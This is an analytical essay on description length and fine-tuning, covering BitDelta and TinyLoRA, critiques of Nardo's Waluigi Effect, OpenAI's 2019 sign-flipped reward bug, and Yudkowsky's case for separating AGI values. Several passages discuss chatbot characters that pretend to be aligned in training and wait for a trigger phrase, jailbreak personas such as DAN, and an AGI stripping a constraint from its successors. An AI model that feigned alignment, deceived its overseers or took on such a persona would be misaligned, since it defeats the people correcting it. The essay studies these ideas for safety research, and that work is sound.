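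| 70B, GSM8K | 52.7 | 47.6 | 48.8 |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. That is fair for the scores themselves, but less so for the gain from fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the compressed 7B model kept 73% of that gain, and the 13B model kept 88%. Many of the other tests are uninformative here because the pretrained and fine-tuned models score almost the same on them, so there was little gain to lose.

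Compressing the changes into a low-rank form, like a LoRA adapter, worked worse. At rank 16, the 7B model scored 5.1 on GSM8K, below the pretrained model. The changes from full fine-tuning spread over many directions in each matrix, so a few directions can't capture them. Tiny adapters can still succeed because training one from the start only requires finding one small change that works, whereas BitDelta has to approximate a particular large change.

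Liu and colleagues began by assuming that fine-tuning adds less new information than pretraining, and they take their result to support this. But for a model with 7 billion parameters, one bit per parameter is still about 7 billion bits, or nearly a gigabyte.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the training data can be far smaller than one bit per parameter. Their largest fine-tuning dataset takes about 3 × 10⁷ bits, while SmolLM3, their smallest model, has 3 × 10⁹ parameters, so one bit per parameter would be 100 times the size of the dataset. As in the scheme with Alice and Bob, anyone who has the starting model and the training procedure needs only the data to reproduce the fine-tuned weights, provided the hardware gives the same results each time. The data and a short script then completely describe the change, including the direction in which each weight moved.

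The paper says that results like BitDelta's "understate" the information that fine-tuning adds, but by the paper's own numbers they overstate it. If the whole change can be described in 3 × 10⁷ bits, a figure of 3 × 10⁹ bits is too high. BitDelta does understate how far the change could be compressed. Training computed the directions in which all 3 billion weights moved from a much smaller dataset, so those directions are not 3 billion separate facts.

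The same argument applies to one of the paper's results. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K stopped rising only when the program reached 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. The team trained those weights on a dataset of 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the training would reach the same score and be less than a thousandth as long.

The comparison can give a different result for a larger training run. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion different tokens in post-training. Even if each token took only one bit after compression, the data would take more than ten times as many bits as recording the direction in which each of the model's 3 billion weights changed. If BitDelta worked well on that model, it would give the shorter description. Both methods give upper bounds, so the lower one is the better estimate.

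### What the starting model supplies

A short change can produce a complex behaviour because the starting model supplies the rest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights. None of their programs got it above 1.1% on GSM8K, even though some were far longer than the 4,358 bits that took the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on a random network can memorise as much random data as one on a pretrained network, so limited capacity doesn't explain the failure. The random network had no knowledge of language or arithmetic for a short program to use.

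The 13 numbers in TinyLoRA are equally useless without their model. They set how far to move along certain directions in that model's weights, and would have a different effect in another model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the weights and only the style of the answers has to change. For example, the update might just make the model write longer solutions, which often improves its mathematics. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance, which makes sense if they already contain more of what the task requires.

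We can put limits on how complex the behaviour itself might be. A program that has no access to the model could contain the compressed weights along with the short program that uses them, so

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + constant

where K(θ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. For a model with billions of parameters, K(θ) may be billions of bits. A conditional complexity of 1,000 bits is therefore compatible with a behaviour that takes about 1,000 bits to describe from nothing and with one that takes billions. Always answering "yes" and solving school mathematics problems can both be a few hundred bytes away from the same pretrained model.

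Measuring I(T_δ; θ) would distinguish these cases, but nobody knows how to do it for a task like GSM8K, because it requires the length of the shortest program that solves the problems without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the quantity could help developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task, publishing its weights doesn't make the task much easier. A short program that brings out the dangerous behaviour isn't enough to show that publishing the weights would make the task much easier, since the task might have been just as easy without the model.

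## Why an opposite is short to describe, and when it is likely

A few hundred bytes can turn a pretrained model into a good solver of school mathematics problems because the model already contains the rest of the information needed. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues similarly that once training has given a chatbot the character its developers want, a short addition should be enough to get the exact opposite character.

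Nardo illustrates the Waluigi effect with a dialogue in which a character called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible and praises bacon and eggs as the patriotic choice. A reader who met Bob on the first page of a novel might believe him, or might suspect that he secretly likes croissants but lives under a regime that bans them. A model that has learned from such novels gives some probability to both the sincere Bob and the pretending Bob when it continues the dialogue.

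Nardo gives three explanations and regards them as versions of the same one. The first is that rules usually appear where people break them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, you expect more discussion of them there than elsewhere. The second is that stories pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits, so anyone who has met the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can roughly guess what Cruella de Vil will be like. Both explanations concern what tends to occur together in text. The third concerns the length of descriptions, and is where Nardo mentions bits of optimisation.

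### A fixed program can reverse every trait

Defining a trait such as politeness from nothing would take a very long program, but its sign (whether the character is polite or rude) takes only one bit. Someone who already has the desired character (the luigi) can therefore describe the opposite (the waluigi) by changing the signs. Nardo writes this in terms of conditional complexity as

K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

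This part of the argument is sound, and we can prove it. Write a program F that reads a list of traits and reverses every sign. F works on any character, so its length c is fixed. If we give it the target t, it prints the opposite w, so

K(w | t) ≤ c

whether the list has 20 traits or a million.

Attaching F to the shortest program for the target also gives a program for the opposite, so K(w) is at most K(t) plus a constant. Reversing every sign twice restores the original, so K(t) is also at most K(w) plus a constant. The target and its opposite are therefore almost equally complex, and Nardo's inequality holds whenever the target's complexity is far above the constant. The inequality fails for a target such as "all yes", because a short program can print the opposite, "all no", without being given the target.

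The proof works equally well in the other direction, since F also turns the opposite back into the target. The length argument therefore can't explain why good characters would turn bad more often than bad ones turn good. A commenter under the post proposed using this symmetry to get a good chatbot by training a bad one and reversing it. Another replied that the opposite of something terrible needn't be good. For example, the opposite of an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible may be one that destroys as many as possible, which sounds about as bad.

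The contrast between complex traits and simple signs also makes partial opposites short to describe, which is more than Nardo needs to show. Suppose the definitions of the 20 toy traits take a million bits. Once those definitions are available, any pattern of signs takes at most 20 more bits, so a polite and patient liar takes almost as few bits to describe as the full opposite. Pretraining has also supplied most of the definitions before anyone starts to build a chatbot. Starting from the target therefore shortens the description of the full opposite only by the difference between a list of 20 signs and one short instruction.

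### Which variants are short

Suppose we know the target pattern and want to describe a variant that reverses exactly k of its 20 traits. We have to say which ones. There are 20!/(k!(20 − k)!) ways to choose them, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is the number of bits we need.

| Variant | Number of such patterns | Bits to describe one, given the target |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except the target (the complement) | 1,048,575 | almost 0, since any of them will do |
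| All 20 traits reversed | 1 | one short instruction |
| One trait reversed | 20 | 4.3 |
| Three traits reversed | 1,140 | 10.2 |
| Ten traits reversed | 184,756 | 17.5 |
| An arbitrary pattern | 1,048,576 | 20 |

The counts for one, three and ten reversals assume that the number of reversals is known. If it isn't, stating a number between 0 and 20 takes up to 4.4 more bits. Ten reversals then take 21.9 bits, so writing out the whole pattern is shorter. Reversing 17 traits takes about as many bits as reversing three, because we can reverse everything and name the three exceptions.

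For most patterns, knowing the target shortens the description little or not at all. There are so few short programs that, whatever language we use, this knowledge can save more than 5 of the 20 bits for at most one pattern in 32.

The length argument therefore covers full opposites and variants that differ from the target, or from its opposite, in a few traits, but not harmful variants in general. For example, a character might behave perfectly until it reads a secret phrase of five words, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Specifying the phrase takes 55 bits, even if you already know how the character behaves the rest of the time.

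Small partial reversals may be a greater danger than the full opposite. Nardo's profile of ChatGPT includes +0.3 for "smart" and −0.2 for "deceitful". Reversing every sign would make the chatbot more deceitful but also less intelligent, while reversing only the sign for "deceitful" would describe a competent liar. One commenter points out that evil twins in fiction usually resemble the original except for one key difference. The commenter describes DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users got from ChatGPT with a long prompt, as friendly and informative but less filtered.

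Almost every pattern belongs to the complement, the set of patterns that don't match the target, so failing to match the target takes no information. A model that is no longer reliably polite has moved into the complement, but it may have no tendency to insult anyone. Showing that a trained behaviour is easy to lose is therefore much weaker evidence than showing that its opposite is easy to get.

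### From a short description to a high probability

Nardo's claim is about how easily the opposite appears, which depends on its probability. Probability is generally linked to description length, but mainly in one direction. Likely characters always have short descriptions relative to the model, because anyone who has the model can use a code in which each character's code word is about as long as its surprisal.

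*algo info theory*, a set of notes on the subject, explains this code with Kraft's inequality. Suppose no code word is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. The lengths l of the code words must then satisfy

Σ 2⁻ˡ ≤ 1

and any lengths that satisfy it are possible. A 1-bit code word uses up half of this budget, and a 5-bit word uses up a thirty-second. Giving "reverse everything" a 5-bit word is like reserving a probability of 1/32 for the opposite. The code is efficient if the opposite really occurs about that often, but choosing the code doesn't make it occur.

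If someone writes a program by flipping coins, the chance that it prints a given object is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, so a short description means a high probability. But a language model learns its probabilities from human text. Nardo suggested in the comments that the number of bits implied by the model's probability should still match K up to a constant, because stories can describe any computation. Even if that is right, the constant could be large, and a gap of 50 bits would make a character with a very short description practically impossible.

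The toy example shows how large the gap can become. Suppose training makes each trait right with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

- The target's surprisal falls from 20 bits to 3.0.
- A variant with one particular trait reversed falls from 20 bits to 6.2.
- A variant with ten particular traits reversed rises from 20 bits to 34.7.
- The full opposite rises from 20 bits to 66.4.

So after training, the full opposite is the least likely of all the patterns, although one short instruction to reverse the signs still describes it. Before training, it was as likely as the target. Now a prompt would have to supply 63.4 bits of evidence to make the two equally likely.

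The result is very different if the traits change together. Suppose the trained model has a 99% chance of playing the target throughout a conversation and a 1% chance of playing the full opposite. The opposite then has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Reaching even odds takes evidence that is 99 times as likely under the opposite as under the target, and log₂ 99 is also about 6.6 bits. One remark could be enough, if the opposite would make it in 99 conversations out of 1,000 and the target in only one. Seven weaker clues, each twice as likely under the opposite, would move the odds slightly past even.

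As with the base model, testing each trait separately can't show whether the traits vary together. A model that plays the target 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time scores the same on each trait as the model with independent traits, but its opposite has a surprisal of 3.3 bits instead of 66.4.

### Opposites that pretend

The count based on evidence corresponds to what Nardo calls semiotic complexity, a character's surprisal S under the language model. In these terms, the claim becomes

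S(waluigi | luigi) ≪ S(waluigi)

The condition on the left side must mean that the chatbot has behaved like the luigi, either in training or earlier in the conversation. If it meant that the chatbot is the luigi, and the chatbot can only be one of the two characters, then it couldn't be the waluigi and the left side would be infinite. Behaving like the luigi rules out a character who is openly the opposite, but not one who is pretending.

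The claim is true in the following case. Suppose that before training, a model gives a total probability of 99 in 100,000 to characters that are sincerely polite and helpful, and 1 in 100,000 to a villain who imitates them perfectly during training. The rest goes to characters that behave in other ways, and training removes them all. This leaves the sincere characters with a total probability of 99% and the villain with 1%, so the villain's surprisal falls from 16.6 bits to 6.6.

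The pretender gains the same 10 bits by which training has shifted the model's outputs. This comes close to Nardo's statement that after many bits of optimisation, the opposite takes few extra bits to specify. But any character that behaves like the target during training gains the same 10 bits, even one whose hidden traits are a random pattern that takes many bits to describe. The ratio of sincere characters to pretenders stays at 99 to 1, so training hasn't made a villain more likely relative to a sincere assistant. One commenter similarly said that asking for helpfulness leaves only the hypotheses consistent with having been helpful, including some harmful characters that look harmless.

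Perfect pretence is a strong requirement. If a pretender slips once in 100 answers, it gets through 1,000 answers without a slip only about four times in 100,000. Training that reliably punishes slips would add 14.5 bits to its surprisal. Another commenter used this reasoning to argue that reinforcement learning weakens every pretender roughly in proportion to how often it slips. Nardo answered a related objection by saying that pretraining and reinforcement learning have already removed the careless pretenders, and that those that remain are deceptive from the start, each waiting for its own trigger phrase.

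Describing one such character takes extra bits for its phrase, but the earlier example has 2⁵⁵ possible five-word phrases, so characters with different triggers can together be as probable as a single character without one. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* makes a comparable point about programs. Code that draws a three-dimensional scene has to include arbitrary choices, such as how to orient the axes. These make the program longer, but each alternative gives a program of about the same length that draws the same scene. A model could therefore have a 1% chance of playing some triggered villain even though each particular villain is extremely unlikely. A user who doesn't know the phrase still has almost no chance of guessing it.

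Nardo also assumes that the weights of the characters in the model's mixture change with the text roughly according to Bayes' rule. But whether there is a pretender can depend on how we split the output into characters. Suppose a chatbot is polite for the first ten replies of every conversation, then becomes rude in half of the conversations. We can describe this as an even mixture of a polite character and a pretender, or as a single moody character. Both descriptions give every reply the same probability, but the pretender has a surprisal of 1 bit in the first and doesn't exist in the second.

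Another commenter suggests that models represent authors more directly than characters. An author can change a character's personality without warning or reveal that everything was a dream, and many authors write inconsistent characters. A sudden change of behaviour is then weaker evidence of what the character will do next.

Nardo also suggested that reinforcement learning creates new pretenders, because some characters see others being removed for bad behaviour and start to pretend. A commenter objected that training adjusts one set of probabilities, and there is no population of characters that could watch this happen. The objection seems right, though training can still favour pretence that the model already represents, or strengthen it if the scoring rewards it.

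### Which opposite, and how good at it?

*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, the reply from 2023, makes three further objections. The first is that most characters don't have a unique opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist preacher, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist. The opposite of Gandalf, the good wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, could be his corrupted colleague Saruman or the dark lord Sauron. A chatbot that answers everything with "plant :3" has no obvious opposite other than a chatbot that doesn't. The reply therefore suggests the term "intuitive" opposite, since there may be no exact one.

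This objection also applies to the proof, because the program F needs a fixed list of traits. Suppose we describe a character by whether it is kind to friends and whether it is kind to strangers. If the target is kind to both, its opposite is cruel to both. We could record the same facts as whether it is kind to friends and whether it treats strangers the same way. Reversing both of these traits gives a character that is cruel to friends but kind to strangers. The two lists contain the same information about the target but give different opposites. If there are four reasonable opposites, choosing one takes only 2 more bits, but we can no longer tell from the claim which behaviour to expect.

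The second objection is that the probability of an opposite is separate from its competence. A model might have a 1% chance of playing a clumsy saboteur or a 1% chance of playing a brilliant one, and the surprisal would be 6.6 bits in both cases. The reply is about whether training a model to be better also makes the opposite more capable. As a rough test, it scores six stories out of ten for how much good and evil they contain. *The Lord of the Rings* gets 10 for both, *Game of Thrones* gets 8 for evil and 2 for good, and many children's stories get 1 for evil and 7 for good. The reply uses these scores to show that a model can learn from stories in which good and evil don't go together. The six pairs of scores do correlate, at 0.61, but so few personal ratings can't settle the question either way.

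The third objection is that the effect should disappear for simple traits such as kindness, because kind and unkind characters both have low surprisal from the start. If an unkind character starts at 2 bits, training for kindness can save at most 2 bits. The saving can be larger for an elaborate character that the starting model would almost never produce. The reply is that the amount of training needed for the effect to begin probably depends heavily on the trait, the training data and the model.

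According to the same reply, Nardo's inequality leaves out the bits needed to overcome the training. "Do the opposite" is a very short instruction for a program that obeys it, but a trained chatbot may refuse. The user then needs a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal. The jailbreak and the description of the opposite can together be longer than the prompt that gets the same character from the base model, which has no refusal to overcome.

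Several comments under Nardo's post also question the claim. One commenter measures complexity in tokens, arguing that a language model is itself the computer that runs the description. A prompt that starts a conversation with Captain Picard, from *Star Trek*, takes four tokens, two for his name and two for the conversation format. Making him evil adds a fifth. That token, the sign, is a fifth of the prompt, or a third if we leave out the conversation format, so it isn't negligible next to the traits. The commenter also gives a 17-token prompt that arguably uses more tokens for the sign than for the traits. These examples weaken Nardo's general contrast between complex traits and simple signs, but one extra token is still a very short way to ask for an opposite.

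The same commenter thinks the claim is backwards, because training ChatGPT to be nice made mean behaviour harder to elicit in almost all circumstances. The rare failures then attracted more attention because they were surprising. Another commenter adds that newer models understand language better, so they follow strange prompts that older models would have missed. A jailbreak that works only on a newer chatbot may therefore result from its greater ability, not its safety training.

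Others find part of the claim intuitive, because a friendly model has to know what unfriendly behaviour is to avoid it. This supports the description-length half of the argument, that the model can represent the opposite, but it doesn't show that the model is inclined to behave that way. Another suggestion is that a network might store several good behaviours so that they all depend on one internal quantity, which is always positive during training. If an unusual prompt made it negative, all of the behaviours might reverse together, and training would have had no examples of this to correct. Such a switch would be a physical version of the program F, but a commenter points out that disturbing the quantity may just make the network incompetent, which puts it in the complement. Only experiments can show how often trained networks contain such switches. A wrong sign in the training objective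 could also reverse behaviour, by a different route.

### The conjecture that models drift into the opposite

Nardo also conjectures that waluigis are "attractor states", meaning that a long enough conversation will end in one and stay there. Nardo argues that a pretender can at any moment make a remark that a luigi would never make, and the luigi's probability then drops to almost zero. No polite remark can rule out the pretender in the same way, because pretenders also make polite remarks.

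A commenter tested this reasoning with a small example. A luigi always writes "A", while a waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two start with equal probability. Each "A" is twice as likely under the luigi, so it provides 1 bit of evidence for the luigi. After ten in a row, the waluigi's probability is only 1/1025. The chance of seeing no "B" in the first n letters is

½ + ½ × 2⁻ⁿ

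and this never falls below one half. Under Bayes' rule, the result is the same as if a coin flip had picked one character at the beginning and kept it. The argument for inevitable drift overlooks the evidence that builds up while nothing bad happens. Nardo agreed that the original argument was "sloppy".

The asymmetry that Nardo noticed still exists, and it shows up in the KL divergence between the two characters' outputs. Averaged over the luigi's outputs, the divergence is 1 bit per letter, because each "A" is only weak evidence against the waluigi. Averaged over the waluigi's outputs, it is infinite, because a single "B" rules out the luigi. Trust therefore builds slowly and can collapse at once, but only if a waluigi had some probability to begin with.

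Other commenters tried to defend the conjecture by pointing out that a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Suppose the window holds ten letters. However long the run of "A"s, the model can process only the last ten, so the waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1025. Suppose also that after writing its first "B", the waluigi writes only "B"s. Each new letter has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being that first "B", so the model is certain to end up as the waluigi eventually.

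This is correct, but the waiting time grows exponentially with the window's length. The first "B" takes about 2,050 letters on average when the window is ten letters long, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ when it is 100 letters long.

Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, gives a version with slower evidence. A luigi always writes a friendly token. A waluigi writes an unfriendly one 10% of the time until the first one appears, and after that it writes unfriendly tokens for as long as one remains in the window. The model starts with a probability of 90% for the luigi and 10% for the waluigi. Nardo shows that in the long run the window always fills with unfriendly tokens. Nardo doesn't say how long this takes, but we can work it out for a window that is already full of friendly tokens:

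| Tokens in the window | Waluigi's remaining probability | Average wait for an unfriendly token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 268 tokens |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 3.4 million tokens |
| 2,048 (as in GPT-3) | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁵ | 5 × 10⁹⁵ tokens |

With the largest window, about 10% of conversations turn unfriendly, nearly all of them within the first 50 tokens, before the window fills. The rest are mathematically certain to turn eventually, but not within any length of time a user would see. These figures depend on how often the waluigi reveals itself. If it does so less often, friendly behaviour is weaker evidence against it, so it stays plausible for longer, but it also takes longer to cause trouble.

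*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* defines an absorbing state as one that the model leaves with a probability close to zero. It says that longer windows generally make these states "stickier", because the model has more evidence and becomes more confident. A long window full of friendly tokens also fits this definition. Nardo's toy model therefore has two stable outcomes in practice, and the starting probabilities largely determine which one a conversation reaches.

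The replies to Nardo raise practical objections too. Robert_AIZI points out that a chatbot needn't lose the beginning of its text. If a token marking the character as a luigi always stays at the front while later tokens drop out, a friendly conversation remains stable. Developers' standing instructions to a chatbot may play this role. The researcher Neel Nanda doubts that the loss of early text matters at all, since users rarely fill a window of 32,000 tokens and nearly all interesting behaviour happens within it. Nardo is inclined to defer to such doubts, but argues that people will learn to fill any window with useful text.

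Even the unfriendly state isn't strictly permanent. Tomek Korbak notes that a language model's last step, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero, so a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo answers that the state would be permanent if the model always chose the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the share of time spent in each state depends on the ratio of the two switching rates. If a chatbot turns unfriendly once in 268 tokens on average and recovers equally fast, it spends half its time in each state. If recovery takes ten times as long, it is unfriendly 91% of the time.

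The conjecture therefore holds only if recovery is rare, and the evidence in 2023 was mostly anecdotal. Nardo cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became rude and never became polite again. Commenters replied that Bing sometimes returned to its usual apologies, and that in one of the cited conversations the user hadn't tried to steer it back. Another commenter described a prompt about an AI called VAUNT, which often took over the world by force but became benevolent about half the time after some 30 events. Villains who pretend to be good are more common in fiction than heroes who pretend to be bad, which supports Nardo's asymmetry. But stories of redemption and of double agents are common too. Nardo accepts that a rude chatbot might be a luigi in disguise, but considers such characters improbable and thinks they would still be deceptive and give users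 forbidden information.

Nardo later withdrew the claim that a turn to the waluigi is inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. One commenter thinks such repetition is far more common than a sudden change of personality. Another expects most of the problem to disappear once the training text contains many conversations with AI assistants that stay helpful or recover quickly from small lapses. Their reasoning is that the model's predictions of how such a conversation continues would then no longer have to be based on novels.

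## What one wrong sign in the objective does

Developers could get the opposite of the behaviour they want in two ways. They could train the model as planned and then reverse its behaviour with a prompt or more training, or they could reverse the objective before training, so that the algorithm rewards what it should punish.

In the toy example, the model has to move much further by some of these routes than by others. In the run where each right trait earns one point, the KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point, leaves each trait with 9:1 odds of being right. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward reverses the odds to 1:9, so the model gets each trait wrong 90% of the time. Because the starting coins were fair, it has moved 10.6 bits, exactly as far as in the intended run.

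Going from the finished model to the same result takes a shift of 50.7 bits. A second run starting from the finished model, with the reward reversed and the same penalty strength, would only undo the first run and return the odds to 1:1. Both figures assume that the traits change independently.

### OpenAI's reversed reward

The best-known sign error of this kind happened at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books cheerfully. The model read 32 to 64 tokens and wrote the next 24. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train GPT-2 on 2 million continuations. When this worked, people preferred the trained model's text to the original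 model's 88% of the time (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019).

In one run, a bug introduced by refactoring the code reversed the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage.

The reversed training produced sexually explicit text rather than sad text, the more obvious opposite of happy text, because of the labelling instructions. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. Explicit text therefore scored lower than sad text, and the reversed training favoured the lowest-scoring text.

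### Why the text stayed fluent

The intended training maximised the average of

R = r − β ln(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the continuation's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model, and the second term is the KL penalty for one continuation. Ziegler and colleagues explain that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't write out the algebra. Their remark makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole of R, because the result would then be

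−R = −r + β ln(π/ρ)

which pays the model for moving away from the starting model. Reversing the penalty's sign once more gives

−r − β ln(π/ρ)

so the two errors cancel in the penalty but not in the reward. The four possible combinations lead to very different text:

| Training favours | Staying close to the starting model | Moving away from it |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | Fluent, cheerful text (intended) | Gibberish |
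| Low scores | Fluent, explicit text (the bug) | Gibberish |

The right-hand column is gibberish because a penalty with the wrong sign rewards improbable text. The best possible model under that objective would always write the single string with the highest total of score and β ln(1/ρ). GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so for a random string of 24 tokens, ln(1/ρ) averages at least 260 nats. With β at 0.1, a value the team used for one of its summarising tasks, this adds an average of at least 26 points to the total. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of only 1 on the starting model's own text, so a string's improbability would affect the total far more than how cheerful or explicit it was.

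Even removing the penalty ruins the text. In a test that rewarded positive sentiment with no penalty, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### How it went unnoticed

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeller stop the run.

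This remedy implies that people were rating the model's text during the run. When the method collects ratings throughout training, the program retrains the reward model 19 times on the growing set of labels. Labellers who correctly gave explicit text the worst ratings would then have trained the reward model to score it even lower, and the reversed training would have favoured it more strongly. A graph of the quantity being maximised would have risen as in a healthy run, so someone had to read the text to notice the problem and have the power to act on it.

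Sign errors are also easy to miss in published formulas. Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the reward model's loss lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would train the reward model to give low scores to the continuations people chose.

### Counting the error in bits

Choosing between plus and minus takes one bit. Identifying which of, say, 1,000 signs in the program to change adds about 10 bits. The faulty program is therefore very close to the correct one, as measured by description length.

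The resulting behaviour was far from the starting model. In the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues normally adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats, or 14.4 bits. If the faulty run had the same target and reached it, the model moved as far as in a correct run. A shift of that size can turn something the starting model does once in 22,000 tries into something the trained model does every time. The paper gives no measurements from the faulty run, so we don't know how rare explicit text was before training.

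Before the first update, a run with the wrong sign has the same model as a correct run, and that model writes ordinary fiction. The wrong sign could therefore lead to explicit text only through training, just as the correct sign would have needed training to lead to cheerful text.

Most of the specification was also in place before the error. A choice among four continuations carries at most 2 bits, so the 5,000 comparisons that were enough for good results in the cheerful task carried at most 10,000 bits. They probably carried much less about the intended standard, because two labellers agreed on the best continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The comparisons defined a scale from worst to best, and the sign determined which way training moved along it.

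We can draw the same distinction using optimisation power. In the toy example, a run that ends at the exact opposite of the target scores 0 bits if we rank patterns by how well they match the target, but 20 bits if we reverse the ranking. The reversed ranking takes one more bit to specify, but an optimiser still has to find the pattern at the top.

Nardo's "few extra bits" specify the opposite, but they are enough to produce it only if something already available can act on them, such as a training program that is about to run or a chatbot that follows an instruction to reverse its character. Changing a sign in the training program after the chatbot is finished has no effect until someone runs the program again.

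### Yudkowsky's case for leaving values out

Two years before the OpenAI paper, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the possibility of such errors should influence how people design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His essay, *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, appeared on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk that an AGI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

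Suppose an AGI contains V, an exact description of what people value. The first premise is that a design that maximises V is close to one that maximises −V. This applies the earlier proof about opposites to goals instead of characters. Besides the danger of a wrong sign, someone could blackmail the AGI by threatening to bring about the worst outcome according to V, which would be the most effective threat given the AGI's values.

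The second premise is that few goals lead to fates worse than death. Most simple goals, pursued to the extreme, would kill us but do nothing worse. An AGI has to identify particular terrible outcomes to bring them about, so leaving out the information needed to do so should keep the design far from one that would cause them.

Yudkowsky thinks an AGI can't be kept far from designs that would cause an ordinary catastrophe, because any AGI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it. He compares it to a calculator that adds 17 and 17, which is very close in design to one that answers −34. Engineers simply try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He argues that fates worse than death are bad enough to justify guarding against even tiny probabilities of them, and that this is feasible because only a narrow range of designs would produce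 them.

Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy. The AGI would maximise V + W, where the worst possible event under W is the creation of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If an error reversed the whole sum, the AGI would fill the universe with such paper, which is no worse than paperclips. He rejects this version because the AGI could work out that its own dislike of the paper is the only reason anyone would produce it. It would then have a motive to remove W from the goals of any successor it built. A decoy event that would sometimes happen anyway might avoid this problem, but W would need a weight small enough that the AGI didn't devote most of its effort to preventing the event.

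The OpenAI bug suggests another weakness in the decoy, which works if an error reverses V and W together. The bug reversed one term of the objective and in effect left the other unchanged. A similar error here would give −V + W, and the AGI would pursue the worst outcome for people while still avoiding the paper.

Yudkowsky's preferred solution is an early AGI that doesn't learn everything people value. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators haven't approved, and the people labelling examples for it would give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label. Suppose V assigns 10 to a good outcome, 0 to death and −1,000 to something worse. An AGI that maximises −V seeks the outcome worse than death. If both bad outcomes get 0, an AGI with the sign reversed is indifferent between them and has no reason to aim for the worse one, which is the narrower target.

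The same idea would probably have made the OpenAI bug less harmful. Ziegler and colleagues already gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. If explicit text had received a fixed score no lower than that of sad text, reversed training would not have rewarded it more than sad text, but the intended training would no longer have favoured sad text over explicit text.

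A reader of the essay describes a more serious form of this drawback. An AGI forced to choose between everyone's death and something worse would have no preference, and it wouldn't help a severely ill person who is begging to die. Another reader doubts that a system can learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because valuing something means preferring it to an alternative. For example, to learn that people value being free of pain, the system has to compare that with being in pain.

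With Yudkowsky's common label, a system can learn that both outcomes are bad without learning which is worse, which partly answers the second reader. He admits that a simple error might still lead back to V another way. Pretraining on human text makes this more plausible, because the text describes what people dread, whatever labels they use later.

### Would anyone notice?

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the OpenAI incident, several commenters argued that such an error would be too obvious to cause a disaster. One said that developers would turn the system off, "as OpenAI did in fact do". But according to OpenAI's account, training had already finished by then.

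The same commenter considered a system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the negative of the intended objective. The commenter put the chance at under one in a million that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed, and thought it would most likely learn nothing, as had happened many times when the commenter made this mistake. This suggests that sign errors are common but rarely produce a fluent system that pursues the opposite of the intended objective. The OpenAI case required two errors whose effects on the penalty happened to cancel.

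Another participant had started from roughly 1 in 3,000, lowered that estimate tenfold during the discussion, and still found the risk far too high for something so bad. Part of the dispute was about what "one in a million" meant. The first commenter had refused to go lower mainly because very small probabilities made them uneasy in general, and thought nobody should act on such a number. A third participant reached a similar figure from the fact that the error had already happened at a major AI company. One incident can't establish a rate, because nobody has counted the correct runs or the sign errors that developers caught and never reported.

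Someone also asked whether an AGI with a reversed objective could behave well during training and turn on people later. Another person replied that deception takes time to learn, so the error would show first. They made an exception for systems that are already capable when developers add the goal, but thought such designs were unlikely. Post-training is closer to this exception than they suggested. GPT-2 could write fluently before it received any reward, which is partly why the reversed run produced readable text so quickly. A more capable starting model would have more skills to use in pursuing a reversed objective.

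Commenters also mentioned safeguards that would stop a one-bit change from having any effect. For example, a computer could store the sign three times and use the majority value. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. But this protects only against random hardware faults. If a programmer writes the wrong sign, all three copies will be wrong.

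Developers can better guard against programming errors by testing the sign directly. They can give the program a continuation that everyone considers good and check that an update makes it more likely. The error is only one bit, so one clear test can reveal it. In the discussion, one participant estimated that an extra hour or so of reading the code would have prevented OpenAI's bug.

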